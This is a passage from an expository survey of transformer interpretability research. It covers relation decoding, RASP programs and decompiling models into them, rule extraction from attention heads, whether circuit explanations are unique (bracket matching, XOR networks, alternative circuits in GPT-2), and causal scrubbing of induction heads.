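That Paris is the capital of France is a fact the model has learned from its training data, so the text need not state it. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether the vector at the subject already gives the answer. For each relation $r$, they approximated the path from the subject's vector $s$ to the vector $o$ that determines the answer:

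$$o \approx W_r\, s + b_r$$

The same matrix $W_r$ and vector $b_r$ must work for every country, or every company. The approximation counts as faithful when it gives the same answer as the model, even if that answer is wrong. It did better than random guessing on every relation and predicted the model's answers on most of them. Versions without the matrix performed poorly, so the representation of a capital is not just that of its country plus a fixed offset.

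For some relations, every linear method performed poorly. For the relation between companies and their chief executives, none of the methods was faithful in more than 6% of cases, although the model, GPT-J, correctly named the heads of 69 companies. A relation can therefore be available to a model even when no linear probe detects it at the subject.

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) gave a model a sentence with two names blanked out, such as one about a woman who is a Bollywood actor's wife and someone else's mother, and asked it to fill in the blanks. Just before the model produced the second name, they recorded what each attention head added to the residual stream. They then trained a linear classifier on these outputs to identify the relation, for example "child", using five examples of each candidate relation.

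With five candidate relations, the classifier's highest accuracy was 91.09%, on Llama 3.1 8B. Using the combined output of the heads gave 86.79% on that model, so adding the heads together loses some information. Using only what the heads brought from the end of the first name gave 64.59%, which suggests that much of the evidence for the relation comes from elsewhere in the sentence. With all 16 relations as candidates, the average F1 score was between 66.8% and 72.1% in four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 scores for individual relations ranged from 39.76% for "part of" to 99.24% for "constellation".

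Each head's output is a sum over the tokens it reads, and the classifier is linear, so its decision splits exactly into contributions from heads and source tokens. If $t$ is the position before the second name, the contribution of token $j$ is

$$\text{TokenScore}(j) = \sum_m \Delta W_m \big[A^{h_m}_{tj}\, W_O^{h_m} v^{h_m}_j\big]_{d_m}$$

Each $m$ stands for one entry $d_m$ of the output of one head $h_m$. $\Delta W_m$ is the classifier's weight on that entry for the chosen relation, minus an average of its weights on that entry for the other relations. In a sentence about a bridge over a river, "crosses" and "bridge" had the highest scores.

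The word "bridge" often occurs in such sentences without stating the relation, so Popovič and Färber checked whether the classifier mostly relied on typical words. This clearly explained only 5.3 to 7.7% of its errors. They stress that the scores explain the classifier's decision rather than the model's computation, and they did not intervene on the model. The prompt also contains phrases such as "mother of", so the experiment doesn't distinguish remembering a relation from reading it in the sentence.

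### What is readable and what the model uses

Of the three kinds of relation, only binding has strong evidence both that the relation can be read from the vectors and that the model uses it. Researchers could estimate the binding labels from the vectors, and swapping the labels reversed the model's answers, while random changes had no effect. For grammar, the evidence shows only that the tree can be partly read from the vectors. The linear maps for facts come closer to showing use, because Hernandez and colleagues judged them against the model's own answers rather than an outside standard. This is still not proof of use, since two different computations can give the same answers.

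Even for binding, the vectors hold only the materials for a relation. The label at "box" and the label at "key" sit at different positions, and something has to compare them. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain attention heads do this, since an attention score can measure how close two labels are. The same could hold for grammar. Expanding Hewitt and Manning's distance gives

$$-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 = 2\,h_i^\top B^\top B\,h_j - \lVert Bh_j\rVert^2 - \lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$$

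The first term on the right has the form of an attention score, with $2B^\top B$ in place of $W_Q^\top W_K$. The last term is the same for every token in the row, so softmax cancels it. If the middle term varies little between words, a head with these weights would attend most to the words that are closest in the tree. The probe needs 64 to 128 dimensions and a BERT head has 64, so one head could roughly represent such a matrix. Some of BERT's heads attend according to grammatical relations, but the probing studies did not test whether those heads compute this distance.

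## The view that relations can be written as rules or programs

Some researchers try to write a rule that describes how a model compares two tokens and what it does with the result. An explicit rule is easy to test, because anyone can apply it by hand to a new text and check whether the model does the same. The proposed rules range from patterns of three tokens to programs with several steps.

### Skip-trigrams and competition for attention

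The simplest of these rules involves three tokens. If A occurred earlier and the current token is B, then C becomes more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram, since any number of tokens may lie between A and B. For example, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the probability of "nes", which continues the name of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Many skip-trigrams copy text. A tokenizer may have a single token for "Ralph" after a space but split the name into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from "R" back to the whole name and raise the probability of "alph". By the eigenvalue test, 10 of the 12 heads in one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models mainly copied.

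In a one-layer model without MLPs, the score of a possible next token $c$ after the current token $x_i$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(c) = D(x_i, c) + \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\, O^h(x_j, c)$$

The table $D$ gives the direct effect of the current token, and $O^h$ is the OV table of head $h$. If the weight $A^h_{ij}$ depended only on the tokens at $i$ and $j$, each term in the double sum would be a skip-trigram with a fixed effect. The model would then be a list of such rules plus the table $D$. Elhage and colleagues describe one-layer models in roughly this way, but they acknowledge in a note that the weight depends on every token the head can attend to.

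This dependence lets a one-layer transformer do things that no list of skip-trigrams can do. Suppose a text consists of A or B, then C or D, then a question mark, and the model has to answer as follows:

- A C ? → yes
- A D ? → no
- B C ? → no
- B D ? → yes

Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the amounts by which rules for the four letters favour "yes" over "no", and let $k$ be the effect of the question mark. The two "yes" answers require $a+c+k>0$ and $b+d+k>0$, so $a+b+c+d+2k$ must be positive. The two "no" answers require $a+d+k<0$ and $b+c+k<0$, so the same sum must be negative. Therefore, no set of independent rules can produce all four answers.

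Two attention heads in a single layer can do this. The table gives the attention scores from the question mark to each token, and what each head adds to the prediction if it attends to that token.

| Token read | Score, head 1 | Head 1 adds | Score, head 2 | Head 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | nothing | 10 | nothing |
| B | 10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |
| C | 0 | "yes" | 0 | "no" |
| D | 0 | "no" | 0 | "yes" |
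| ? | −10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |

If the text contains B, head 1 gives B nearly all its attention and adds almost nothing. If the text contains A instead, head 1 attends to C or D and adds the right answer. Head 2 does the same for texts that begin with B. The rule "C … ? → yes" is visible in the weights of head 1, but it has almost no effect when B is present.

This model can still be described as a set of skip-trigrams that compete for attention, but the effect of each rule then depends on the scores of the other tokens, so it cannot be read from the rule's own table entries. Adding four-token rules such as "A … C … ? → yes" would solve this puzzle. But softmax can combine any number of tokens, so for any fixed rule length there are similar puzzles that a one-layer model can solve and rules of that length cannot.

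### A programming language for attention

Skip-trigrams also cannot express a computation in which one head uses the result of another. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language for expressing such computations. Its programs work on whole sequences at once, and its operations correspond to parts of a transformer.

The operation "select" states a relation between positions. It takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, and tests the condition for every pair. The operation "aggregate" then averages the values at the selected positions. For example, with the condition "key is less than query",

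$$\mathrm{select}([0,1,2],[1,2,3],<) = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row belongs to one query. Aggregating the values 10, 20 and 30 with this table gives 10, 15 and 20, since the second query averages the first two values and the third query averages all three. A select and an aggregate together correspond to an attention head, and the condition corresponds to the QK circuit. Other operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does. RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

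A program of two steps can copy a string in which every token is different. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, give a version for models that read from left to right. In simplified notation it is

```
previous = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
next     = aggregate(select(previous, tokens, ==), tokens)
```

The first line stores at each position the token just before it. The second line finds the position whose stored token equals the current token and retrieves the token there. Suppose the string is "d a c b", with a start marker before it, an end marker after it, and a second start marker that asks for the copy:

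| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | d | a | c | b | end | start |
| Previous | none | start | d | a | c | b | end |

At position 7 the current token is "start". Position 2 is the only one that stores "start", so the program outputs "d", which becomes the token at position 8. Position 3 stores "d", so the next output is "a". The same step gives "c" from position 4 and "b" from position 5. Position 6 stores "b", so the program outputs the end marker and stops.

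The two lines are a previous-token head and an induction head, written as a program. The program also shows that the method fails on the string "d a d b", where positions 3 and 5 would both store "d" and the second line would average "a" and "b".

Zhou and colleagues found the same difference in trained transformers. Models trained to copy strings of up to 40 distinct tokens also copied strings of 50 perfectly. When the strings contained only two different tokens, the models failed on strings longer than those in training. They conjecture that transformers tend to handle longer inputs than they were trained on when a short program in a restricted version of RASP solves the task at every length. They present this as a way to predict behaviour and do not claim that the trained weights implement the program.

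The compiler in *Tracr* (2023) can turn RASP programs into transformers, so these programs are possible descriptions of a model. But when Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on eight tasks, the attention patterns clearly matched the program for the task in only one case. For reversing a string, the match was partial. A second-layer head attended to the mirror-image position, as the program does, but the first layer seemed to find the string's length in a different way.

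The sorting program needs two layers, but models with one layer averaged 99.0% accuracy, compared with 99.8% for models with two. The smaller models seem to have counted how often each token occurred, which is enough to sort tokens from a small alphabet. Removing a layer from the models that reverse strings, however, lowered their accuracy from 99.9% to 23.1%. A program that solves a task therefore gives an upper limit on the size of transformer the task needs, but a trained model may use a different method.

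### Recovering programs from trained models

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from the trained weights instead. They translate the whole model into a program and then remove the parts it doesn't need.

A condition in RASP is either true or false, whereas a trained head computes graded scores. Their version of the language, D-RASP, therefore allows any table of scores in a select operation and uses softmax to aggregate. The translation begins with two variables, the token and the position. Let $t_i$ and $p_i$ be lists of zeros with a single 1 that marks which token stands at position $i$ and which position it is. The first residual vector is then $x_i = Et_i + Pp_i$, where $E$ and $P$ hold the embeddings of tokens and positions. With $W$ for $W_Q^\top W_K$, the score of a first-layer head becomes

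$$s_{ij} = t_i^\top(E^\top WE)\,t_j + t_i^\top(E^\top WP)\,p_j + p_i^\top(P^\top WE)\,t_j + p_i^\top(P^\top WP)\,p_j$$

Each term becomes one line of the program. The rows and columns of $E^\top WE$ stand for tokens, so a reader can look up how strongly one token attends to another. This works without an SAE because the program keeps a separate variable for each route information can take to a position, such as "tokens gathered by head 2 in layer 1".

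The translation is exact under one assumption about layer normalisation. This step subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their spread, which differs from token to token. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the division:

$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\mathrm{spread}(x)}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta$$

They train the constants $\gamma'$ so that the model's predictions change as little as possible. The method fails if the replacement still changes them too much. It also works only for models with a learned embedding for each position, like GPT-2, not those with rotary encoding.

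The full program is far too long to read. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, the number of variables grows from 2 before the first layer to 2,000 before the fourth. Each head needs a line for every pair of variables, so the fourth layer alone takes about 16 million lines.

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues attach a gate to each part and train the gates to shut off as many parts as possible while keeping the predictions close to the original model's. They begin with large groups of lines, so they never have to write out the whole program. They then replace the remaining tables with simple conditions, such as "key equals query", where possible.

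A program counts as a success if it matches the model on at least 90% of test inputs, where a match means the same prediction at every position that counted in training. The program is compared with the model's answers rather than the correct ones, so it has to reproduce the model's mistakes too.

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Their algorithmic tasks included copying, sorting and addition. The other tasks were formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as all strings of correctly matched brackets. For each task, the table covers the model that handled long inputs best.

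| Tasks | Number of tasks | Programs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, model handles longer inputs | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, model does not | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language, model handles longer inputs | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language, model does not | 3 | 0 |

The largest reduction was for a four-layer model that finds the most frequent token in a string. Its program shrank from 16,201,616 lines to 3. The short program attends equally to all tokens to compute each token's share of the string, then uses these shares as the scores for the answer.

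For copying distinct tokens, the method recovered the two-step program from a model with two layers of one head each. The first head's condition was "key position is one before query position", and the second head matched the current token with the stored one. For sorting, the recovered program attends most to tokens slightly larger than the current one, then picks the strongest candidate as the next token.

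This is better evidence than a match between a program and a model's answers, because Huang and colleagues obtained each program by removing parts of the model's own computation. The link between handling long inputs and having a short program is less strict than it appears in the table. The models for five formal languages, including the language of strings without three zeros in a row, worked on long inputs, but the method failed on them because they depended on the true layer normalisation. These models may still follow a short program that the method could not find.

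Exceptions also occur in the other direction. Huang and colleagues retrained models from ten random starting points on several tasks, including finding the more frequent bit in each of three interleaved strings. On this task, none of the ten models reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs, but the method still recovered programs from two of them.

Some of the failures may come from requiring a match on long inputs, where a model that has not learned the task can behave erratically. Huang and colleagues examined six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on the longest. When they required a match only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, three of the six passed the layer-normalisation test. The other three still failed, so their behaviour seems complicated even on short inputs.

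These models are small, with at most four layers and 256 dimensions, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that a short program could describe a whole language model, which also has to learn grammar and facts about the world. They think a language model might contain short programs for particular tasks, and cite induction heads as a reason to expect this.

### Rules for the output of GPT-2's heads

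Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules that describe the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, rather than the whole model. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each head's output, then looked for rules that predict when a given feature from that SAE is active. They took the features of the head's input from an existing SAE.

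A query feature $u_q$ and a key feature $u_k$ give a skip-gram rule for an output feature if two scores computed from the weights are both positive. The attention score is $u_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K u_k$, the factor from QK attribution. The value score is $r^\top W_V u_k$, where $r$ is the direction that detects the output feature in the head's values, and it measures how far the key feature promotes the output feature. Under the rule, the output feature should be active when the current token has the query feature and that token or an earlier one has the key feature. For example, one feature in the first layer is active at "then" in sentences such as "If that's his attitude, then", and the single rule "If … then" explains most of its behaviour.

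The input SAE has 24,576 features, so there are about 604 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how strongly each pair affected the output feature on a small set of texts. An output feature's description is a list of its top pairs, and it predicts that the feature is active if any of them occurs.

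About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, although the test was fairly easy. Half of the test texts were the ones where the feature was most active, and the other half were random texts where it was inactive. A random text is unlikely to resemble a real example, so a rule that is too broad will rarely fail the test. The descriptions were worse for heads in higher layers, which needed more rules.

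Describing some features requires a rule about what is missing from the text. One first-layer feature follows the pattern ":// … com" and is active at the end of web addresses, unless "twitter" occurs in the text. The "com" position has an attention score of 0.079 for "://" and 0.097 for "twitter". The corresponding value scores are 0.119 and −0.007, so "twitter" has little direct effect on the output feature and mostly takes attention away from "://", as B does from C in the puzzle with four answers. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. Someone who read only the texts that activate the feature would see ordinary web addresses and could easily miss the exception.

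Absence rules seem to be common, but the paper is inconsistent about how common, reporting them for over a quarter of features in one place and for most skip-gram features in another. For each feature, Friedman and colleagues checked only the strongest pair and looked for a competing key feature in the weights. Such a competitor may rarely occur in practice. Between 5 and 25% of the texts that contained a skip-gram pattern also contained its competitor, and the output feature was weaker on average in those texts. For first-layer features, they also inserted a word that triggers the competitor, and each additional copy weakened the output feature further.

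Other features depend on how often something occurs. One is more active when the word "games" appears several times in a text, but a list of skip-grams predicts the same result for one occurrence as for five. Friedman and colleagues found only a few such counting rules, and their search for pairs does not find them automatically.

Their method also assumes that each rule needs only one feature per token and that the key feature that attracts attention also promotes the output, though neither has to be true. An attention score adds up many pairs of features, so "If … then" might work only when the two words are close together. A head that responds to adjectives in the previous position would choose the token by its position but use its meaning for the output. The search could miss this relation because different features would have the high attention score and the high value score.

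In the first layer, the input features correspond to particular tokens, so the conditions of a rule are exact. In higher layers, rules connect features that also need a description. One can replace these features with rules from the layer below, but the list of rules then grows with every layer and omits whatever the MLPs contributed. Even in the first layer, the right-hand side of a rule is a feature that Friedman and colleagues do not define formally. The rule specifies when that feature becomes active, but not what the rest of the model does with it.

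## Whether one behaviour allows only one description

More than one program or rule may match a model's behaviour equally well. Even in a single head, different queries and keys can produce the same scores. The problem is more serious for whole models. If two models solve a task equally well with unrelated attention patterns, neither pattern reveals much about how to solve the task. And if several incompatible algorithms fit one model, finding one of them does not show that the model uses it.

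### What nested brackets require of attention

In a correctly nested string, each closing bracket matches the most recent bracket that is still open, so "[()]" is correct and "([)]" is not. Programs usually check this with a stack, a list that changes only at its end. They add each opening bracket to the list and remove it when its partner arrives, so the last item determines which closing bracket may come next. An attention head could do the same job by attending from each token to the last bracket still open. After "[()", for example, it would attend to "[". Researchers reported such stack-like patterns in trained transformers in 2020.

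Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked whether a model that solves the task must have this pattern. They analysed two-layer models in which the first layer's output at each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and nesting depth. Real models are less constrained, so any variety among the simplified models should also be possible in real ones.

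Their argument starts from the fact that inserting a matched pair "()" into a string leaves the same brackets open, so the prediction should stay the same. Let $o$ and $c$ be the first layer's vectors at the opening and closing bracket of the pair, and $r$ its vector at the closing bracket from which the second layer's head reads. With $W$ for $W_Q^\top W_K$, and $v_o$ and $v_c$ for the pair's value vectors after subtracting the mean of their entries, the pair adds

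$$S = e^{r^\top W o}\,v_o + e^{r^\top W c}\,v_c$$

to the head's output. The softmax denominator is missing because layer normalisation rescales the output to a fixed length anyway.

Ten thousand inserted pairs add $10{,}000\,S$. If $S$ had any length at all, this term would eventually swamp everything else in the sum. After rescaling, "[()()()…" and "(()()()…" would then be almost indistinguishable to the rest of the model, although the outer bracket needs "]" in one case and ")" in the other. A model that is right at every length must therefore have $S = 0$. This means that $v_o$ and $v_c$ point in opposite directions, and that the attention makes up for any difference in their lengths:

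$$r^\top W(o-c) = \ln\frac{\lVert v_c\rVert}{\lVert v_o\rVert}$$

The right-hand side does not contain $r$. For any two closing brackets with vectors $r$ and $r'$, it follows that

$$(r-r')^\top W\,(o-c) = 0$$

Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. The gap between the scores of a pair's two brackets must be the same whichever closing bracket attends to them. The head need not attend to the last open bracket to meet this condition. They also proved a converse, that in a suitable construction with a large enough MLP after the attention, a model that meets the condition can solve the task.

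A head that gives every token the same score meets the condition, since all the gaps are zero. Such a head could solve the task if the value vector had one entry for each combination of bracket type and depth. An opening bracket puts 1 in its entry, and the matching closing bracket puts −1 in the same entry. After "[()(", the matched pair cancels in the average, which leaves positive entries only for "square, depth 1" and "round, depth 2". The MLP then finds the deepest of these entries and predicts that the next closing bracket must be round. Wen and colleagues also trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these were over 99% accurate.

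### What trained models learned

Wen and colleagues tested whether training favours the stack-like pattern even if other solutions exist. They trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 tokens, with two types of bracket nested at most four deep. The models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most of their attention patterns were not stack-like. Even models that differed only in their random starting weights had different patterns.

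The difference between two patterns is the sum of the squared differences between their weights. On one string of 16 brackets, the average difference over 40 starting points was 2.20 for models with position encoding and 2.27 for models without it. Patterns drawn at random differed by 2.85, so the trained models' patterns differed from one another nearly as much as random ones.

However, when the researchers fixed the first layer to one encoding of type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24, so the variety depends on how tightly the architecture constrains the solution. The models trained in the ordinary way were much less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 tokens. Penalising a model for changing its predictions when matched pairs were inserted made its attention more balanced and improved its accuracy on long strings. Some of the variety may therefore come from models that had learned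 the task only approximately.

Wen and colleagues direct this result at what they call "myopic" methods, which interpret one attention pattern or one weight matrix in isolation. For weight matrices, they prove separately that deleting weights from a large random transformer can produce close approximations of two quite different models, with any one chosen matrix the same in both. Someone who examined only that matrix could not tell which of the two models it came from. They add that their results do not contradict attempts to work out the whole circuit of a particular model.

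### A readable program behind uniform attention

Huang and colleagues made such an attempt when they translated whole models into programs and removed the unnecessary lines. One of their models had learned strings of brackets nested up to four deep, with only one type of bracket. At each position, it had to list every token that could come next. The program they recovered has three main steps:

1. The head attends equally to all the tokens so far, which gives the share of start markers, opening brackets and closing brackets in the text.
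2. The MLP compares these shares. An opening bracket may come next if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of start markers. A closing bracket may come next if opening brackets outnumber closing ones, and the string may end if the two are equal.
3. The model outputs the tokens that pass.

There is always exactly one start marker, so its share shows how long the text is and lets the MLP recover the actual counts. The rule gives these results on three short strings:

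| Text so far | Start marker | Opening | Closing | May come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | opening bracket or end |
| ( | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | either bracket |
| ( ( ( ( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | closing bracket |

The head puts the same weight on every token, so someone who looked only at its attention pattern might conclude that it had learned nothing about brackets. The structure is in what the head copies and how the MLP uses it. This supports the warning against interpreting attention patterns in isolation, but also shows that a model with an uninformative pattern can still have a short and exact description.

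The reply covers only part of the original problem. Counting is enough for one type of bracket but not for two, because "([" and "[(" contain the same brackets but must be closed in different orders. The method also produced more complicated programs at depths two and twelve, with different weights for opening and closing brackets, and it failed at depth three because the model depended on true layer normalisation.

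Huang and colleagues also compared programs from models that differed only in their random starting weights. For finding the most frequent token, ten models had seven different sets of essential connections, but all ten yielded the same program. The program leaves out which head or layer performs each step, so models that differ only in where the steps happen get the same description. However, seven models that copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats yielded four different programs. The models themselves may use different methods.

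### Many algorithms in one small network

It would be more troubling if a single fixed network had several incompatible descriptions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for them in a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. Formulas for this include "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They counted 56 such formulas within a limited depth.

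They tried the two usual ways of explaining a network. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, and then interpret its neurons. They found 85 perfect circuits. They then tried to label every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, such as "and", in a way that fitted the neuron's activity. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent labellings.

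The second way starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. To test a match, researchers replace an intermediate result with its value from another input, make the corresponding change in the neurons, and check whether the algorithm and the network still give the same answer. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms and found 159 matches between them and the network that passed perfectly. Both algorithms had at least one such match, so the test could not determine which one the network used.

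As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so there is some reason to hope that they are more constrained than a network trained on one.

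The simplicity of the task also matters. Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may be misleading, but reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They consider several other responses:

- One could drop the demand for a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help people control it.
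- Preferring the smallest circuit is unlikely to be enough. It did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different account.
- Stricter tests could require an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out.

### Alternative circuits in language models

Later work found many circuits for one task in pretrained language models too. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a part that can complete sentences like the one about John and Mary with everything else switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first part's connections. The two parts had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about as many as expected by chance, yet each chose the right name every time. The researchers conclude that the model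 contains many mechanisms for the task, all of which operate normally.

Their own figures give some reason to doubt this. When they removed only the first part, accuracy fell to 46.2%, although nearly all of the second part was still there. The second part can do the task with the rest of the model switched off, but this does not show that it does so when the rest is running.

Different circuits may also be different samples of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one copying task, using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most conditions were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits'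 performance. Swapping internal states between texts with common and rare tokens gave no sign of separate computations.

Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Under one rule the model copied from the text, and under the other it used a memorised table. The tests distinguished the two. Repeated searches under identical conditions also returned different circuits, so the search procedure accounts for much of the variety among the circuits.

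*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that one accurate circuit can combine several mechanisms, because a model may process different examples of the same task differently. The paper therefore groups examples by how the model processes them before looking for a circuit in each group.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons on two-step questions, such as the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. Giving the whole group the values it had for the first step alone usually made three small language models prefer the answer to that step ("France") to the final answer ("Paris"). In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group had this effect, two subsets with no neuron in common each had it too. This happened mostly when the model was less sure of its original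 answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

### Comparing models without describing them

If a model can have many acceptable descriptions, comparing one description from each of two models may reveal little about whether the models work the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test that needs no description of either model. The test relies on the idea that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

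Since nobody can list all these models, Sun and Toneva generate some of them. They alter parts of a model that do not affect its performance on the task, and assume that the altered version still has the same interpretation. They then ask whether the original's internal vectors are closer to those of its altered version or to those of the other model. "Close" here means that a linear map can convert one set of vectors into the other with little error. They repeat the comparison many times, starting from each model in turn. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of trials in which a model is at least as close to its own altered version, the result is

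$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \lvert p_1 + p_2 - 1\rvert$$

If the two models work in the same way, each should be closer to the other model than to its own altered version about half the time. Both shares are then about 0.5, and the congruity is close to 1. If each model is always closer to its own altered version, both shares are 1 and the congruity is 0.

They first applied the test to models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms in RASP for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and check the result, and two use counting to detect duplicates. All the transformers were at least 96% accurate, so their answers gave little indication of which algorithm they used. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group,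 but only 0.01 between sorting and counting models. The test therefore detected a difference in method.

Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Earlier studies had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with those studies. But the families differ in their training data and architecture, which could make their internal vectors differ even if they used the same method. Sun and Toneva also cannot fully explain why one of the smaller Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 small, and another with GPT-2 medium.

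The test avoids the problem of multiple descriptions by comparing sets of models rather than single circuits. Its result depends on which alterations count as harmless, and Sun and Toneva acknowledge that researchers can know two models are equivalent without knowing what either one does. But if a small model is equivalent to a large one, researchers might only need to interpret the small one.

### Finding where descriptions disagree

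Two descriptions compete only if they predict different results for some new input or some intervention. With two types of bracket, inputs such as "([" and "[(" are enough to distinguish counting from a stack. With one type, both methods give the right answer for every string, so only an intervention can distinguish them. One such intervention is to hide a single opening bracket from the head. If the head counts, hiding any opening bracket should have the same effect, but if it follows the stack-like pattern, hiding the last open bracket should matter far more than hiding one that has already been closed.

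This kind of test works only if both descriptions make a prediction. A circuit that leaves out a neuron may imply nothing about what happens when someone changes that neuron, in which case it cannot conflict with a circuit that includes the neuron. The stricter standard that Méloux and colleagues suggest would help, because an explanation that has to cover every state can be wrong about more states.

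The descriptions also have to specify the kind of intervention. In another experiment, Yavuz studied 12 neurons in a small model that chose between two capitals for a country. Setting the neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The model needs the neurons to be active, but there is no evidence that they carry information about the particular country.

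Some descriptions may agree on every input and every intervention anyone can try. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which assume different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Physicists use whichever makes a problem easier. The 75 circuits for copying may be a similar case, since swapping tokens and internal states revealed no reliable difference between them. However, Makou and colleagues did not test individual token positions or features, where a difference could still appear.

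## Whether descriptions hold beyond the examples they came from

Researchers usually work out what an attention head does from a small number of prompts. Their description can fit those prompts and still be wrong about ordinary text, either because it misstates when the head attends to a token or because the head also does other things. Induction and indirect object identification (the task with John and Mary) are two of the most studied cases, and later tests changed the original account of both.

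### Testing the simple account of induction

In the simplest account of an induction head, the query contains only the current token, the key contains only what a previous-token head copied from one position back, and the value contains only the token at the key's own position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar mechanism. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduces a way to measure how much of a model's performance such an account explains. Any such account implies that some internal vectors don't matter for the task. Researchers replace those vectors with ones from an unrelated text, and if the account is right, the model should predict as well as before.

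In the post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood's researchers applied this method to a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. They used web texts ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's average loss on these texts was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received an unrelated text. They scored each account by how much of this difference it restored:

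$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{0.213 - \text{loss under the account}}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

The simple account recovered only 35%, and the researchers then added to it step by step. Each row of the table keeps the additions from the rows above. The first three columns of figures show the results of testing the claims about queries, keys and values separately.

| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
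|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Plus the usual effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Plus the last three tokens in queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Plus first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first addition was needed because many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, and this changes that token's vector predictably before the induction heads read it. The second lets the induction heads match more than one token. If a text mentions "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later repeats "D" and "urs", both repeated tokens can help the heads find "ley". The last addition covers heads that attend to every earlier copy of a word such as "Democratic". In the first layer all these copies have the same embedding, so such a head gets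 the same information as it would from attending only to the current token.

Another version recovered 91% by leaving several first-layer heads untouched, but it gives less information about what those heads do. A description can therefore become more accurate by becoming vaguer, and the percentage alone does not show this.

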